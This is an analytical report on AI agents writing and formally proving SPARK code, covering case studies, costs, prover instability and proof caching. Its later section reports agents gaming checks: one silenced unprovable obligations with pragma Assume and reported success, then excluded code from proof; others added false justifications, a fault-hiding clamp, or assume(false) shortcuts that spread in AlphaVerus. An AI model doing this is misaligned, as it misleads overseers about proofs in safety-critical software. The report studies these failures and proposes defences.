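AdaCore's most ambitious announced result is a proof at the Platinum level. AdaCore's *Content by M. Anthony Aiello* lists the post *Foundational Cryptography in SPARK*, in which AI wrote and proved code for AES, SHA-256 and HMAC "with no human guidance". HMAC uses a hash function and a secret key to detect tampering with a message. The specifications came from the US National Security Agency and were written in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms precisely.

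Philipp's agent had already proved AES and the SHA-2 hashes, which include SHA-256, against ghost models, but those specifications came from a different source. When an agent writes both the model and the code, it can misread the standard the same way in both, and the proof will still succeed. An outside specification removes most of that risk. Someone still has to check the translation from Cryptol into SPARK contracts, but that is a much smaller task than checking the code.

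These algorithms are also close to the best case for Platinum, because they are old, thoroughly documented and exactly specified, and they use no floating-point arithmetic. The drone service had hardly any written requirements, and no one could have supplied a complete specification to prove it against. The cryptographic result therefore suggests that a good specification can remove the need for a supervisor during the proof, but few programs have such a specification.

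### What skill files contribute

Both Philipp and AdaCore rely on skill files. Philipp's contains rules for writing provable SPARK, worked examples and the procedure for diagnosing unproved checks. Philipp started it from a report compiled by an AI research tool and had the agent add what it learned after every project. The agent learned to write Isabelle proofs from a second file, built the same way.

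AdaCore publishes its own instruction file for agents, *gnatprove*, which covers running GNATprove, writing contracts and ghost code, and organising a long series of proof attempts. The file is part of AdaCore's *skills*, a collection of instructions for agents that work on Ada and SPARK. It includes lessons from both the rover and the memory server.

Users on the Ada forum have found the skill file helpful. In *How to easily use AI Skills with your Ada projects*, one says that an agent without a skill tends to get stuck for a while before eventually working out the answer. On this account, the file mainly saves time. This only partly fits the drone service and the memory server, because the agent did not discover narrow types or ownership annotations by itself.

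Agents also do not always follow the instructions they are given. The skill file recommends narrow numeric types, but Aiello found that the agent's compliance during a proof was "hit or miss", so the rover's types had to be handled in a separate step before the proof.

The assertions already in a program can also guide an agent. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) had an agent repair a seven-year-old SPARK proof that newer provers no longer accepted. The agent needed only a few hints because the code was already correct and its assertions recorded why.

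The best result for a skill file comes from the drone service, where AdaCore reports that the agent completed the Silver proof automatically using the first draft of the file. But Aiello had drawn the lessons in that draft from the same service, so the agent already had guidance based on the code it was tested on. The rover is a fairer test because the code was new, and there the agent still needed some direction. Qwen3-Coder went from 0 to 19 solved tasks after someone explained one idiom, so it is plausible that a skill file has a large effect, but nobody has published a comparison of the same agent with and without a skill file on a set of new SPARK systems.

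The lack of a comparison also affects the rest of the evidence. These case reports show convincingly that agents can write and prove SPARK systems, because Philipp and AdaCore have published much of the code and anyone with GNATprove can rerun the proofs. They give little basis for estimating how often an agent would succeed. Philipp reports completing every module attempted, but the target was flexible. A post-quantum scheme counted as complete at Silver, and the SSH, IKEv2 and Matrix programs are prototypes. AdaCore chose which projects to write about, and readers can't know how many others it abandoned.

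A proper test would not be hard to design. Researchers could choose twenty C or C++ components in advance, without regard to how easy they look, and fix the level of proof for each. They would then run the same agent several times on every component, with and without the skill file, give it no other help, and publish every failed run.

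## What proof and proof repair cost with a model in the loop

Formal proof has usually been expensive because it takes a lot of skilled labour. Agents replace much of that labour with model use, which vendors charge for, and prover time on ordinary computers. Someone still has to supervise the agent, and the proofs need upkeep when the code or tools change. Nobody appears to have published figures for all four costs on one project, and most published times measure different things.

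### The claim of a 20 to 40 times saving

Philipp compares an agent with a human developer on FrodoKEM, one of the post-quantum key exchange schemes. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, which Philipp counts as 240 working hours, to write a comparable implementation and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, so the ratio is 40 to 1. Adding the time for review and for building the skill file lowers it to about 20 to 1, which implies a total of roughly 12 hours.

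Philipp also says that the reported hours already cover direction and review, so it is unclear what the extra six hours were spent on. Any of that time that went on the skill file is only needed once, so it adds less time per module for a team with 20 modules than for a team that builds the file for just one.

Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only", but the paper's abstract applies the 20 to 40 times saving to the whole collection, which one comparison can't support. An experienced SPARK developer might have finished FrodoKEM in two weeks, or 80 hours, and the ratio would then be about 13 with six hours of supervision and 7 with twelve. The junior developer may also have spent part of the six weeks learning skills that the agent's supervisor already had. Both FrodoKEM proofs stop at Silver, so they are little evidence of the saving on a proof that the code computes the right function.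 Philipp reports that later modules took comparable effort from the supervisor, but there is no human time to compare them with.

The ratio also leaves out money. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model charges. At an assumed rate of 100 euros an hour, the supervision comes to 1,600 euros, and the model charges add less than a tenth of that. For these projects, an error in the estimated hours would affect the total cost far more than a change in the model's price.

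That may not hold for other agents. In *Djinnlang* (2026), a person writes only a specification, and an agent writes the program and its proof. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, completed three programs in 33 minutes for about $47. Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5.1, took 21 hours and cost $1,026 with the same specifications. It spent about $666 of that making the programs faster and most of the rest on one program, a data compressor, largely to prove that its compression was optimal. Codex's programs were three to four hundred times slower than Claude Code's. The choice of agent changed the cost about twentyfold, as much as the lower end of Philipp's claimed saving.

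### AdaCore's times

AdaCore's reports on the systems that Aiello built with agents also give times, but none has a human baseline.

| Work | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM | About 6 hours | Human supervision |
| Drone service | A couple of weeks, part-time | Calendar time to prove most of the service to Silver with Aiello's help |
| Rover's position estimator | About 4 hours | The agent's Silver proof, after preparation |
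| Memory server | Just over a week, part-time | Calendar time for the whole translation and proof |

The four hours for the rover, which look best, leave out a good deal of work. Before the proof, Aiello and the agent built a test system that replayed recorded drives, and they also removed duplicated code and tightened the numeric types. These steps made the proof possible, so a fair total would include the time they took, which AdaCore doesn't give.

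The time reported for the memory server covers much more of the job. AdaCore describes it as largely background effort rather than eight-hour days, so the human hours could be anywhere from a few to several dozen. For the drone service, Aiello reports progressing "much, much faster" than he would have alone, which is an expert's impression and not a measurement.

### Model use and prover time

None of these SPARK reports shows how much of the model use went on proof. *LARK* (2026), a study of programs for graphics processors, does. Its agents prove in Lean that an existing program is equivalent to its specification, and on the easier group of tasks the two main proofs took 95% to 99% of the tokens. That figure doesn't include tokens for writing the programs, but it shows that stating and reviewing a theorem can take far fewer tokens than proving it.

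Prover time depends heavily on how many checks fail. GNATprove stops working on a check once one prover succeeds, but if none can settle it, each prover runs to its time limit. If a program has 100 checks that none of the three provers can settle, running one prover at a time could take 25 minutes on those checks at level 2, where the limit is 5 seconds per prover, and five hours at level 4, where the limit is 60 seconds.

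Each failed repair adds another prover run. Even Marmaragan's small limit of 12 candidates per case can mean 12 runs. A full run on Philipp's collection takes hours. An agent can save time by running GNATprove on only one subprogram or line while it works, and leaving the full run until the end.

Ochem found that the prover, not the model, took up most of the time in a proof repair session, but considers prover time much cheaper than model time. If that is right, an agent should generally run the prover instead of reasoning at length about whether a check will pass, although people still have to wait for the prover to finish.

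### Why a proof of correct code can stop working

A GNATprove proof is less durable than a mathematician's written proof because the file usually contains only hints, such as invariants and assertions, rather than the full argument. Automatic provers search for the rest. They use rules of thumb to order the facts they try, and stop when they reach their limit.

A new version of a prover may use different heuristics and search in a different order. A small edit can also change the search by adding a fact or reordering existing ones. If a check used to take 4 seconds and now takes 7, it fails under a 5-second limit, even though the code is as correct as before. GNATprove then reports an unproved check, as it might if the edit had introduced a bug, and someone has to find out which has happened.

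In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured this effect for cvc5 and Z3, two of the provers GNATprove uses. They took logical problems from other verification tools and a solver competition and shuffled the statements in each problem, which doesn't change its meaning. They called a problem unstable if the running times of its shuffled versions varied by at least as much as their average, or if some versions succeeded while a substantial share timed out.

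Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen problems were unstable, depending on the source and the prover. In some cases, one order took almost no time and another took nearly 16 minutes. Harder problems tended to be less stable, and Z3 was unstable on 29% of the hard problems from one kind of verification tool. None of the problems came from GNATprove, so the percentages may not carry over, but the pattern suggests that a proof that only just succeeds is the most likely to break later. If even 1% of Philipp's 49,280 obligations failed after an upgrade, someone would have almost 500 to investigate.

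### Repairing old proofs

Ochem's agent repaired a seven-year-old proof that had failed after a change of prover, although the code was unchanged. The code moves data securely between memory buffers, and AdaCore's *Proving Memory Operations* (2019) describes the original proof. Ochem knew that the repair meant running the proof, finding the failed checks, retrying them with longer limits, and adding or adjusting assertions where that wasn't enough. He expected this to take several days of focused work and had put it off for years.

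Ochem gave the agent the code and the 2019 article and discussed the general strategy with it. The agent finished the repair in about an hour. He then asked it to reduce the prover time, and it cut the settings from level 4 with a 600-second limit to level 2 with a 120-second limit. A check that none of the three provers can prove now takes at most 6 minutes of prover time, down from 30. The lower limit also makes later repairs faster.

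The figure of several days is Ochem's estimate, since nobody did the repair by hand. The case was also favourable because Ochem knew the code was correct, so the agent never had to determine whether a failed check pointed to a bug. After an edit to the code, that would need to be determined first.

Many unproved checks need very little repair. The ledger of adacovex (2026), a tool that assesses the documentation, tests and proofs of Ada projects, records how the project dealt with 110 checks that GNATprove 16.1.0 had left unproved in August 2026. Most had simply reached the default limit on reasoning steps, and a higher limit was enough to prove them. A handful needed changes to contracts or code. One was in a loop that converts a number of days into a date by subtracting a year's days at a time. The repair stored the length of the year in a constant and tested it just before the subtraction,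 roughly like this:

```ada
Year_Days : constant Natural := Days_In_Year (Yr);
--  ...
if Days_Left >= Year_Days then
   Days_Left := Days_Left - Year_Days;   --  cannot go below zero
```

The prover could then verify directly that the subtraction was safe. By September the program had grown, and the ledger listed 876 checks, all proved.

The ledger also corrects an earlier count of 168 unproved checks out of 509, which nobody could reproduce. A fresh run on the old code found 369 checks, of which 59 were unproved at the default limit and 11 at level 4. A count of unproved checks means little without the prover's settings. The ledger mentions no AI agent and gives no hours, so it shows what kinds of repair unproved checks can need, but not how much time an agent would have saved.

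Some repairs may be simple enough to need no model. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) studied Lean proofs that broke when someone reorganised the program. A fixed edit, adding one name to one line of the proof, repaired 109 of the 139 failures it could apply to. Lean and SPARK proofs break for different reasons, but trying a simple repair first makes sense for both. In SPARK, that usually means raising the step limit.

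Other repairs take little prover time but a lot of human work. When a check can't be proved in time, NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation* suggests more steps, loop invariants or lemmas, but also a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition. The last two change the subprogram's contract. An agent might make such a change in seconds, but a person then has to review the contract again, and possibly the code that relies on it.

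### Checking every change

Proofs are easier to maintain if every code change triggers a new proof run, because the team learns at once which change broke the proof. Every proposed change to the memory server, for example, must pass a full Silver proof, and a single unproved check blocks the change.

A proof from scratch takes about 23 minutes on the machines that GitHub provides for such jobs, compared with about two on Aiello's own computer. Aiello worried that people who had to wait 23 minutes for every change would eventually make the proof optional, so he caches earlier results. With the cache, a run takes under a minute if the change creates no new proof obligations. Most changes create some and take a few minutes.

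Kanig (2017), in *Hash it and Cache it*, explains how GNATprove's cache worked when AdaCore introduced it. GNATprove first translated the program into an intermediate file for the provers. It then computed a hash, a short fingerprint, from that file and the relevant settings. If the cache already held a result for that hash, GNATprove reused it, and otherwise it ran the proof. Team members could share a cache, which could save them time by letting them reuse each other's results.

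The danger is that GNATprove trusts what it finds there. A wrong or outdated entry could make an unproved check look proved. Aiello relies on four safeguards:

- GNATprove looks up results by the proof obligation itself. Code that changes an obligation has no stored result under the new one, so GNATprove has to prove it again.
- The name of the cache includes a fingerprint of the tool versions. After an upgrade, the old results are no longer found and every check gets a new proof.
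- A nightly job deletes all the caches and proves everything from scratch, so a bad entry should not survive for much more than a day.
- Only the main branch and the nightly job can write to the cache. Someone working on a separate branch, or an agent, can read stored results but can't add false ones.

Even with caching, checks can time out on slow machines because GNATprove's levels set their limits in seconds. A check that needs 3 seconds on a fast laptop may need 6 on a machine half as fast, and so exceed a 5-second limit. Aiello had to set a 10-second limit for the GitHub runs to avoid such failures.

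AdaCore's *How to Run GNATprove* recommends limiting the number of reasoning steps instead, because the count doesn't depend on the machine's speed. The adacovex project uses a limit of 10,000 steps. GNATprove can also replay a saved proof with the prover that succeeded last time, but Aiello found this too clumsy to use.

### Costs that nobody has measured

The most obvious gap in the records is the effort spent on failed attempts. The agent's first try at the drone service used what AdaCore calls "a bunch of time and tokens" and proved very little. Aiello abandoned several approaches to the rover's Gold proof without recording how much effort they took. The adacovex ledger lists 13 functions that the project left out of the proof because the remaining checks were too hard, but it doesn't give the hours spent on them.

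Failed attempts can greatly increase the labor per finished module. If an agent succeeds on one module in three and every attempt takes six hours of supervision, each finished module takes 18 hours. Compared with 240 hours by hand, the reduction in labor falls from a factor of 40 to about 13. Philipp completed every module attempted, so this correction would not apply there, but a company with less suitable code couldn't count on the same success rate. Woven by Toyota's projected savings on MISRA repairs are similarly hard to judge without knowing the cost of the repairs that engineers reject.

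Philipp expects the main work to move from writing software to writing and reviewing its specification, but does not report separate hours for either task. The nearest figure is for C, where Amilon and colleagues needed about two weeks per truck module to write the specification and verify the existing code. If specifying a SPARK module took that long, cutting the proof from weeks to hours would still leave about two weeks of work. The saving would be larger for AdaCore's AES and SHA-256 proofs, because the US National Security Agency had already written the specifications.

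Long-term upkeep is also unmeasured. Ochem's agent repaired a proof whose assertions a person had written to explain why the code was correct. Philipp's and Aiello's agent-written proofs date from 2026, and nobody has yet reported taking one through a major prover upgrade. The assertions in these proofs may be just as useful to a future agent, or many of them may explain little and have only happened to help one version of the provers.

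## Passing the checker without meeting the intent

The reports on agents also describe code that passed its checks, or seemed to, without doing what the agent's supervisor wanted. Sometimes the agent had exempted the code from proof, made the property easier to prove, wrongly described code that GNATprove could not analyse, or written a faulty program whose specification did not cover the fault. Similarly, a repair made for MISRA C compliance can remove an analyser's message without fixing the fault.

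### Exempting code from proof

The clearest case comes from the first version of ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum key exchange schemes Philipp supervised. The agent used `pragma Assume` to pass obligations it could not prove, then reported success. A human reviewer caught this, and the skill file now forbids using the pragma to compensate for weak code or contracts. The rule stopped the assumptions, but the agent then used `SPARK_Mode => Off` to exclude code from proof in many places.

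The agent that translated the drone service used the remaining exemption, `pragma Annotate`. AdaCore reports that it "littered" the code with pragmas justifying the failed checks, and says this is not unusual for agents struggling with a problem. Some of those justifications were probably false, because the code contained a real bug (the sensor footprints of infinite or negative width) and could not be proved as it stood.

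A wrong exemption can leave a program less safe than if the agent had reported the check as unproved. According to AdaCore's user guide, one benefit of a Silver proof is that a team can compile the program without run-time checks, which makes it faster. If the team does this after the agent has wrongly justified an overflow check, the program has neither a proof nor a run-time check for that operation, and an overflow would go unnoticed.

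A false assumption can also spoil the proofs that come after it. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, demonstrates this with hax, a tool that translates Rust code into F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. Kobeissi's term for the general problem is a "verification facade": someone really does verify the code, but the verification covers less than it appears to. One of the paper's five demonstrations prepares a secret key for Ed25519 signatures. The top bit of the key's last byte should be 0, but the code sets it to 1 and then assumes that it is 0:

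```rust
s[31] = s[31] | 0x80;              // sets the top bit to 1
assume!((s[31] & 0x80) == 0);      // states that the top bit is 0
```

These lines contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so F* accepts every later claim in the function, true or false. *The Verification Facade* (2026), an account from Kobeissi's own firm, Symbolic Software, reports that F* proved every obligation in this example. Tests that signed a message and verified the signature also passed, because the arithmetic works for any key. Only a test of the prepared key itself would find the bug.

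`pragma Assume` carries the same risk in SPARK. But Kobeissi built the examples to show what hax allows, so they are not evidence that agents write such code. The firm had also spent two months publishing faults in the products of Cryspen, the company behind hax, though it has released the code for all five so others can check them.

### Proving something easier

An agent can leave every check switched on and still produce a worthless proof by changing what GNATprove has to prove. Suppose it gives `Double_Number` this contract and leaves the body alone:

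```ada
procedure Double_Number (X : in Natural; Result : out Natural) with
  Pre  => X = 0,
  Post => Result = 2 * X;
```

The proof is valid. If `X` is 0, the loop never runs, nothing can overflow, and `Result` is 0, as the postcondition requires. GNATprove would also prove the procedure if the loop added 3 on each pass instead of 2, because no permitted input makes the loop run.

A precondition can legitimately narrow the inputs. The original one, `X <= Natural'Last / 2`, also excludes half the range, and the proof fails without it. The other precondition is useless because it excludes inputs that callers need, and GNATprove's only information about those needs is the calls in the program. It checks the precondition at each call, so a caller that passes 5 will produce an unproved check. In a complete SPARK program, the useless contract should therefore lead to unproved checks in the calling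 code.

If a new library has no callers yet, an overly strict precondition won't cause any proof to fail. GNATprove also won't catch violations in calls from code outside SPARK, because it assumes that those calls meet the preconditions. NVIDIA's process assigns people to make sure they do. An agent could also copy `X = 0` into the caller's own precondition, which moves the problem to that caller's callers.

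None of the published SPARK reports describes a precondition this absurd. The nearest case is the rover's position estimator, where the agent went back to plain `Float` after Aiello argued against it. The agent said noise in the GPS readings would push the estimate outside any narrow range. Its clean Silver proof used `Float` for the whole estimated state, not just for the coordinates it had asked about, and the limits were now in the preconditions of `Predict` and `Update`.

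AdaCore reports that Aiello was irritated at first but came to accept the result. He had asked for a Silver proof of the estimator, and this was one. His acceptance seems fair, and narrow types might well have failed anyway, since the proof would have had to show that the estimator's results stayed in range at every step. But the hard part of the problem had moved to the control loop, which had to meet the new preconditions and was not part of the request.

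The agent also took a smaller shortcut in the control loop. When converting the gyroscope's reading, it added a clamp, which replaces any value outside a range with the nearest limit. A clamp makes a range check easy to prove, but it can hide faults. If the conversion factor were ten times too large, for example, most fast turns would register as the maximum. AdaCore calls the clamp "indefensible". When Aiello challenged it, the agent removed it and restructured the conversion, which GNATprove then proved easily. The clamp was unnecessary for the proof because the sensor sends a 16-bit number in steps of 0.000122 radians per second, so no reading can exceed the stated limit of 4.

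Before the agents existed, AdaCore's user guide warned people against changing a program just to get fewer messages, which it calls "pleasing the tools".

### Misdescribing outside code

The agent's declarations for the memory server left out the database's own state, so GNATprove treated `Changes` as always returning the same answer. GNATprove also warned that a call to `Close`, which ends the database connection, did nothing, because the declaration of `Close` had only an input parameter and mentioned no other effect. The warning was correct for that declaration, and it came from the same omission that made `Changes` unsafe to reason about. It looks like a nuisance message, though, because closing a connection obviously does something. AdaCore says that such warnings are often the only sign that the description of outside code is wrong.

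The agent had ignored 148 warnings. They did not prevent a Silver proof, which requires GNATprove to prove every check, because a warning is not a failed check. Aiello worked through them until none were left.

Even a careful declaration is an assumption about the C code. The corrected version of `Close` has a postcondition that the connection is null afterwards, and GNATprove accepts this without proof. Aiello read the C function to confirm that the postcondition holds, and built the tests so that the program checks it after each call and stops with an error if it is false.

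A declaration can also omit too much to be useful. Another of Kobeissi's examples is the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The proof library that comes with hax declares the rotation function without specifying what it returns, so F* would also accept rotations of 15, 11, 7 and 6. Published test vectors, which give the correct output for particular inputs, would expose the wrong version immediately.

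### Errors that no obligation covered

Philipp's collection contained two defects that passed every proof without any exemption.

The first defect was in FrodoKEM, which encodes a secret message in a grid of 64 numbers. In the smallest version, the message has 128 bits, so each number carries two. The larger versions have messages of 192 and 256 bits and need three and four bits per number, respectively, but the agent's encoder always used two. GNATprove found no run-time errors, because an encoder can stay within its arrays and avoid overflow while encoding the wrong thing. The smallest version also passed its published test vectors, so only the vectors for the larger versions exposed the defect.

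Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but strictly, the specification did not define what the encoder should produce. The FrodoKEM proof goes only as far as the Silver level, so it did not depend on such a definition.

The second defect was in SSH, where the two computers first agree on a shared secret, K, and a hash of their opening exchange, H. They then derive several keys by hashing K and H with a letter that identifies the key, X, and a session identifier. The agent swapped two of these fields:

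```text
Standard:  hash (K, H, X, session identifier)
Agent:     hash (K, X, H, session identifier)
```

The opening handshake still worked, because it depends on H but not on the derived keys. The fault appeared when the agent's program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, which had derived different keys. If the agent had tested its code only against itself, both ends would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

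A stronger contract might not have helped here. If the agent had misread the standard, it would probably have written the same wrong order into the contract, and GNATprove would have proved that the code matched it. A contract that someone else wrote from the standard would have exposed the swap.

The memory server had two faults of this kind, and Aiello found both by testing. He first replayed a scripted session through the Python original and the SPARK version, and their answers matched. But the script used a stand-in for the embedder, the component that turns text into lists of numbers so the server can search by meaning. Aiello then ran both versions side by side in his daily work and compared their answers.

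The comparison showed that the real embedder was padding short texts to 128 tokens, which the Python version did not do. For the shortest texts, the similarity between the two versions' results was 0.31 instead of the expected 1.0. AdaCore says Aiello would have missed this without the comparison, and the server would have performed much worse. The other fault was minor. The SPARK version cut headlines at 100 bytes instead of 100 characters, so those containing em dashes, which take three bytes each, came out slightly short.

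### An ignored error code in MISRA C

Two required MISRA guidelines cover the results that functions return. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 17.7* gives the first as "The value returned by a function having non-void return type shall be used". MathWorks advises casting the value to `void` if it isn't needed. The second, in MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.7*, is narrower: "If a function returns error information, then that error information shall be tested".

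Suppose a brake controller saves its calibration, and the function that does this returns an error code.

```c
save_calibration(&data);             /* breaks both guidelines */

(void)save_calibration(&data);       /* satisfies Rule 17.7 only */

if (save_calibration(&data) != SAVE_OK)
{
    report_fault(FAULT_CALIBRATION); /* satisfies both */
}
```

If the save fails, both versions continue with the old calibration. A model that receives only the message about Rule 17.7 can remove it by adding `(void)` before the call.

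MISRA's own documents confirm that the rule does not cover this fault. In a mapping of MISRA C:2025 to a public catalogue of software weaknesses, MISRA (2025) lists only Directive 4.7 for unchecked return values. It rates the coverage "weak" because it comes from a directive rather than a specific rule. MISRA (2025) also maps the 2023 edition to the CERT C standard, with the same result for CERT's rule on errors from library functions.

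An analyser that checks Directive 4.7 may not catch the cast either. The table shows how MathWorks' analyser treats `pthread_attr_init`, a library function that can fail.

| What the program does with the result | Check for Rule 17.7 | Directive 4.7 as worded | Check for Directive 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Casts it to `void` | Passes | Violation | Passes |
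| Stores it but never tests it | Passes | Violation | Violation |
| Tests it | Passes | Complies | Passes |

MathWorks says it supports the directive only partially. Its analyser rejects the cast for functions it classes as critical, such as the one that creates a thread. But it covers only standard functions, so it would miss the project's own `save_calibration`. One of IAR's checks, described in *MISRAC2012-Dir-4.7_a*, flags code that ignores the result of `malloc` but passes code that stores the result and never tests it. It is off by default.

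Human programmers use the `void` cast too. In the mailing list thread *Next steps for MISRA C Rule 17.7 in XEN* (2025), Xen hypervisor developers discuss how to deal with a large number of violations. Their general plan was to use `void` casts for functions that return errors, and project-wide deviations for functions that return optional information. According to earlier notes in the same thread, a comment should explain why each value is ignored. A cast can be sensible when there is a good reason for it, but the analyser accepts it with or without one.

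It is unclear how often models make this repair. Umer saw Copilot silence messages about unused variables with `void` casts, but those variables held checksums, not error codes. The published results from Woven by Toyota, Critical Software and the ESA project do not include counts of repairs that discard an error. Researchers could measure this by collecting calls whose error codes a program ignores, asking a model to fix the violations, and then forcing each called function to fail to check whether the program responds. A program repaired with only a cast would still ignore the failure.

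### Evasion, literal compliance and error

Not all of these cases are cheating. An agent evades a check if it knows that the check fails and arranges for the failure not to count. It complies literally if it follows the wording of the request but doesn't do what the person wanted. Sometimes it makes a mistake.

The ML-KEM case is the best evidence of evasion. GNATprove had shown the agent which obligations were unproved, and the agent silenced them and reported success. When a rule blocked that method, the agent used another, which is hard to explain as a single slip. Philipp does not quote the agent's report, so it is unclear whether the agent disclosed the assumptions or misled its supervisor by leaving them out. The case therefore supports the claim that agents bypass checks they cannot pass, but not the stronger claim that they try to deceive anyone.

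The drone case supports even less, because the `Annotate` pragma and its stated reason are visible in the source code, and AdaCore does not say that the agent claimed to have finished the proof.

The rover's `Float` types are a case of literal compliance, since the agent delivered the proof that Aiello had asked for. The ignored warnings are partly another case, because a request for a Silver proof does not mention warnings. The faulty declarations that caused the warnings look more like ignorance, since they did not help the agent pass any check. Aiello had to work with the agent for a considerable time to get the model of the database right.

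The FrodoKEM, SSH and embedder faults were errors rather than attempts to evade a check, since no check had failed. The checks in place were too narrow to catch them, and an honest programmer could have made all three.

### Whether models learn to do this

In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) describe a shortcut that spread through their system, which uses the open model Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus over several rounds. Translations that pass become examples in the prompts for later rounds. A filter normally removes bad translations before they are reused, but the researchers switched it off for a test on 100 programs.

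At first, only one translation contained `assume(false)`, a contradiction that makes any program verify. Because that translation passed, it became an example in the prompt, and the model was soon using the statement in every program. When the researchers blocked that statement, the model found other ways to pass, including trivial specifications and a rarely used debugging feature that allows infinite loops. The researchers never changed the model's weights, so the behavior spread entirely through the prompt.

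Philipp's agent updates its skill file after each project, so an unnoticed shortcut could also become advice for the next one. Philipp reports no case of this, and a person can read the file and delete a bad entry. Shortcuts learned through training on a checker's verdicts are more lasting. Tan found that a model trained this way learned to exploit weak Dafny contracts.

None of this shows whether models have learned to use the `void` cast to silence MISRA messages. They could easily have learned it from human code, since it is a common idiom and MathWorks' documentation recommends it for values a program does not need.

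### Banning exemptions

Philipp enforces the ban on misusing `pragma Assume` through the skill file and human review, without an automatic check, because some exemptions are legitimate. SPARK cannot model network sockets or the operating system's source of random numbers, so code that uses them has to be outside the proof, and a blanket ban on `SPARK_Mode => Off` would be wrong.

That is a good reason not to ban exemptions entirely, but the check can still be automated. A team could decide before the agent starts which units may be outside SPARK, and a script could reject exemptions for any others. The SPARK track of the vericoding benchmark already rejects such exemptions automatically, though its tasks are small and have no socket code that would need one.

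The script would need a complete list of exemptions, which is hard to draw up. Searching for the word `Annotate` would find the drone agent's justifications, but it would also find the ownership annotations that let GNATprove rule out leaked database connections in the memory server. The script therefore has to check what each annotation does. `Skip_Proof`, for instance, excludes a subprogram from proof. A search for `pragma Assume` would miss an axiom like the one Aiello added for the sine function.

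An agent also needs something acceptable to do when a proof fails. A run-time check, like those on the rover's two unproved postconditions, is one option. The difference from an assumption is easy to see in a sketch:

```ada
pragma Assume (Speed <= Limit);    --  GNATprove takes this on trust

if Speed > Limit then              --  the program tests it
   raise Navigation_Error;
end if;
```

After either version, GNATprove can use the fact that `Speed` is within the limit. The second version guarantees this, because execution continues only if it is true. However, it may also interrupt the program with an exception, which something else has to handle safely.

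No ban on exemptions would have caught the precondition `X = 0`, which uses none.

### Reviewing contracts

AdaCore's drone report recommends that people read the public subprograms and their contracts carefully and only skim the rest of the code. This would catch `X = 0` immediately but could miss `pragma Assume`, which can sit deep inside a subprogram's body. The advice is safe only if something else, such as a script, lists every exemption for the reviewer.

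NVIDIA's broader process requires peer review not only of exemptions but also of any suppressed warning of the kind that GNATprove is guaranteed to issue when something needs human review. It also lists what people must confirm about code that GNATprove cannot analyse, including which data that code reads and changes. Someone who checked `Changes` against that list should have noticed that it reads the database. NVIDIA wrote the process for human programmers, and it may be slow to apply to the work of an agent that produces a thousand lines in an afternoon.

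Some of this review can be automatic. The filter in AlphaVerus has three parts:

1. A set of rules searches the text for known tricks, such as `assume(false)`, code marked as external to the verifier, and trivial preconditions.
2. A model compares each translation with the Dafny original several times, and the system rejects the translation if enough of the comparisons find a mismatch.
3. Another model tries to satisfy the specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the verifier accepts any of its 32 attempts, the specification is too weak and the system discards the translation.

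The third part would work well on `Double_Number`. A body containing only `Result := 0` passes under the precondition `X = 0` but fails under the proper contract, which shows that the first contract is useless.

A test that rejects a module whenever a trivial program satisfies its contract would reject nearly every Silver module, because Silver modules may have no postconditions. It would also miss a contract that is strict but wrong. If the SSH contract had the two fields in the wrong order, trivial programs would fail and a program that used that order would pass.

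Aggarwal and colleagues removed all three parts of the filter together, so their experiment does not show how much each part contributes. With the filter in place, the system translated about 45% of the 562 programs in its main run. The filter can still fail, because two of its parts depend on a language model's judgement or ingenuity.

Programmers can test for contradictions more easily by temporarily adding `pragma Assert (False)` at a suspicious point. GNATprove then tries to prove something impossible. If it succeeds, either the facts before that point contradict each other or no permitted input reaches it. The proof would succeed inside the loop of `Double_Number` with `X = 0`. Symbolic Software recommends that hax run a similar test on every assumption. The method misses assumptions that are false but consistent, such as a claim that a sensor never reads above 100 when it sometimes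 reads 200.

### Independent tests and other implementations

Tests from outside the project exposed the FrodoKEM and SSH defects, which neither Philipp's proofs nor the human review of the specifications had exposed. These tests worked because the agent had not written them, so they did not contain its misreadings. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in each. Philipp did not separately audit the agent's tests.

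Test vectors have to cover every variant of a program. A team that tested only the smallest version of FrodoKEM would have had a complete Silver proof and a perfect test score, but its encoder would have been wrong for every larger version. Published vectors also exist only for standardised algorithms, not for software such as a company's own brake controller.

Comparing the code with another implementation, if one exists, can fill that gap. For the memory server, this comparison revealed faults that the proof and the scripted test had missed. But the other implementation has to be correct, and the drone service's original C++ code had errors.

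For programs with no second implementation, Philipp suggests having several agents independently implement the same standard and comparing the results. Engineers have long considered this technique, called N-version programming, too expensive, but agents make it cheap. Comparing the versions would expose the SSH defect if at least one agent got the order right. Agents running on the same model might all misread the standard in the same way, though, and Philipp proposes testing how often that happens. Philipp also suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the text. GNATprove could then check code against the standard's own definition of the keys, and swapping two fields would make the proof fail.
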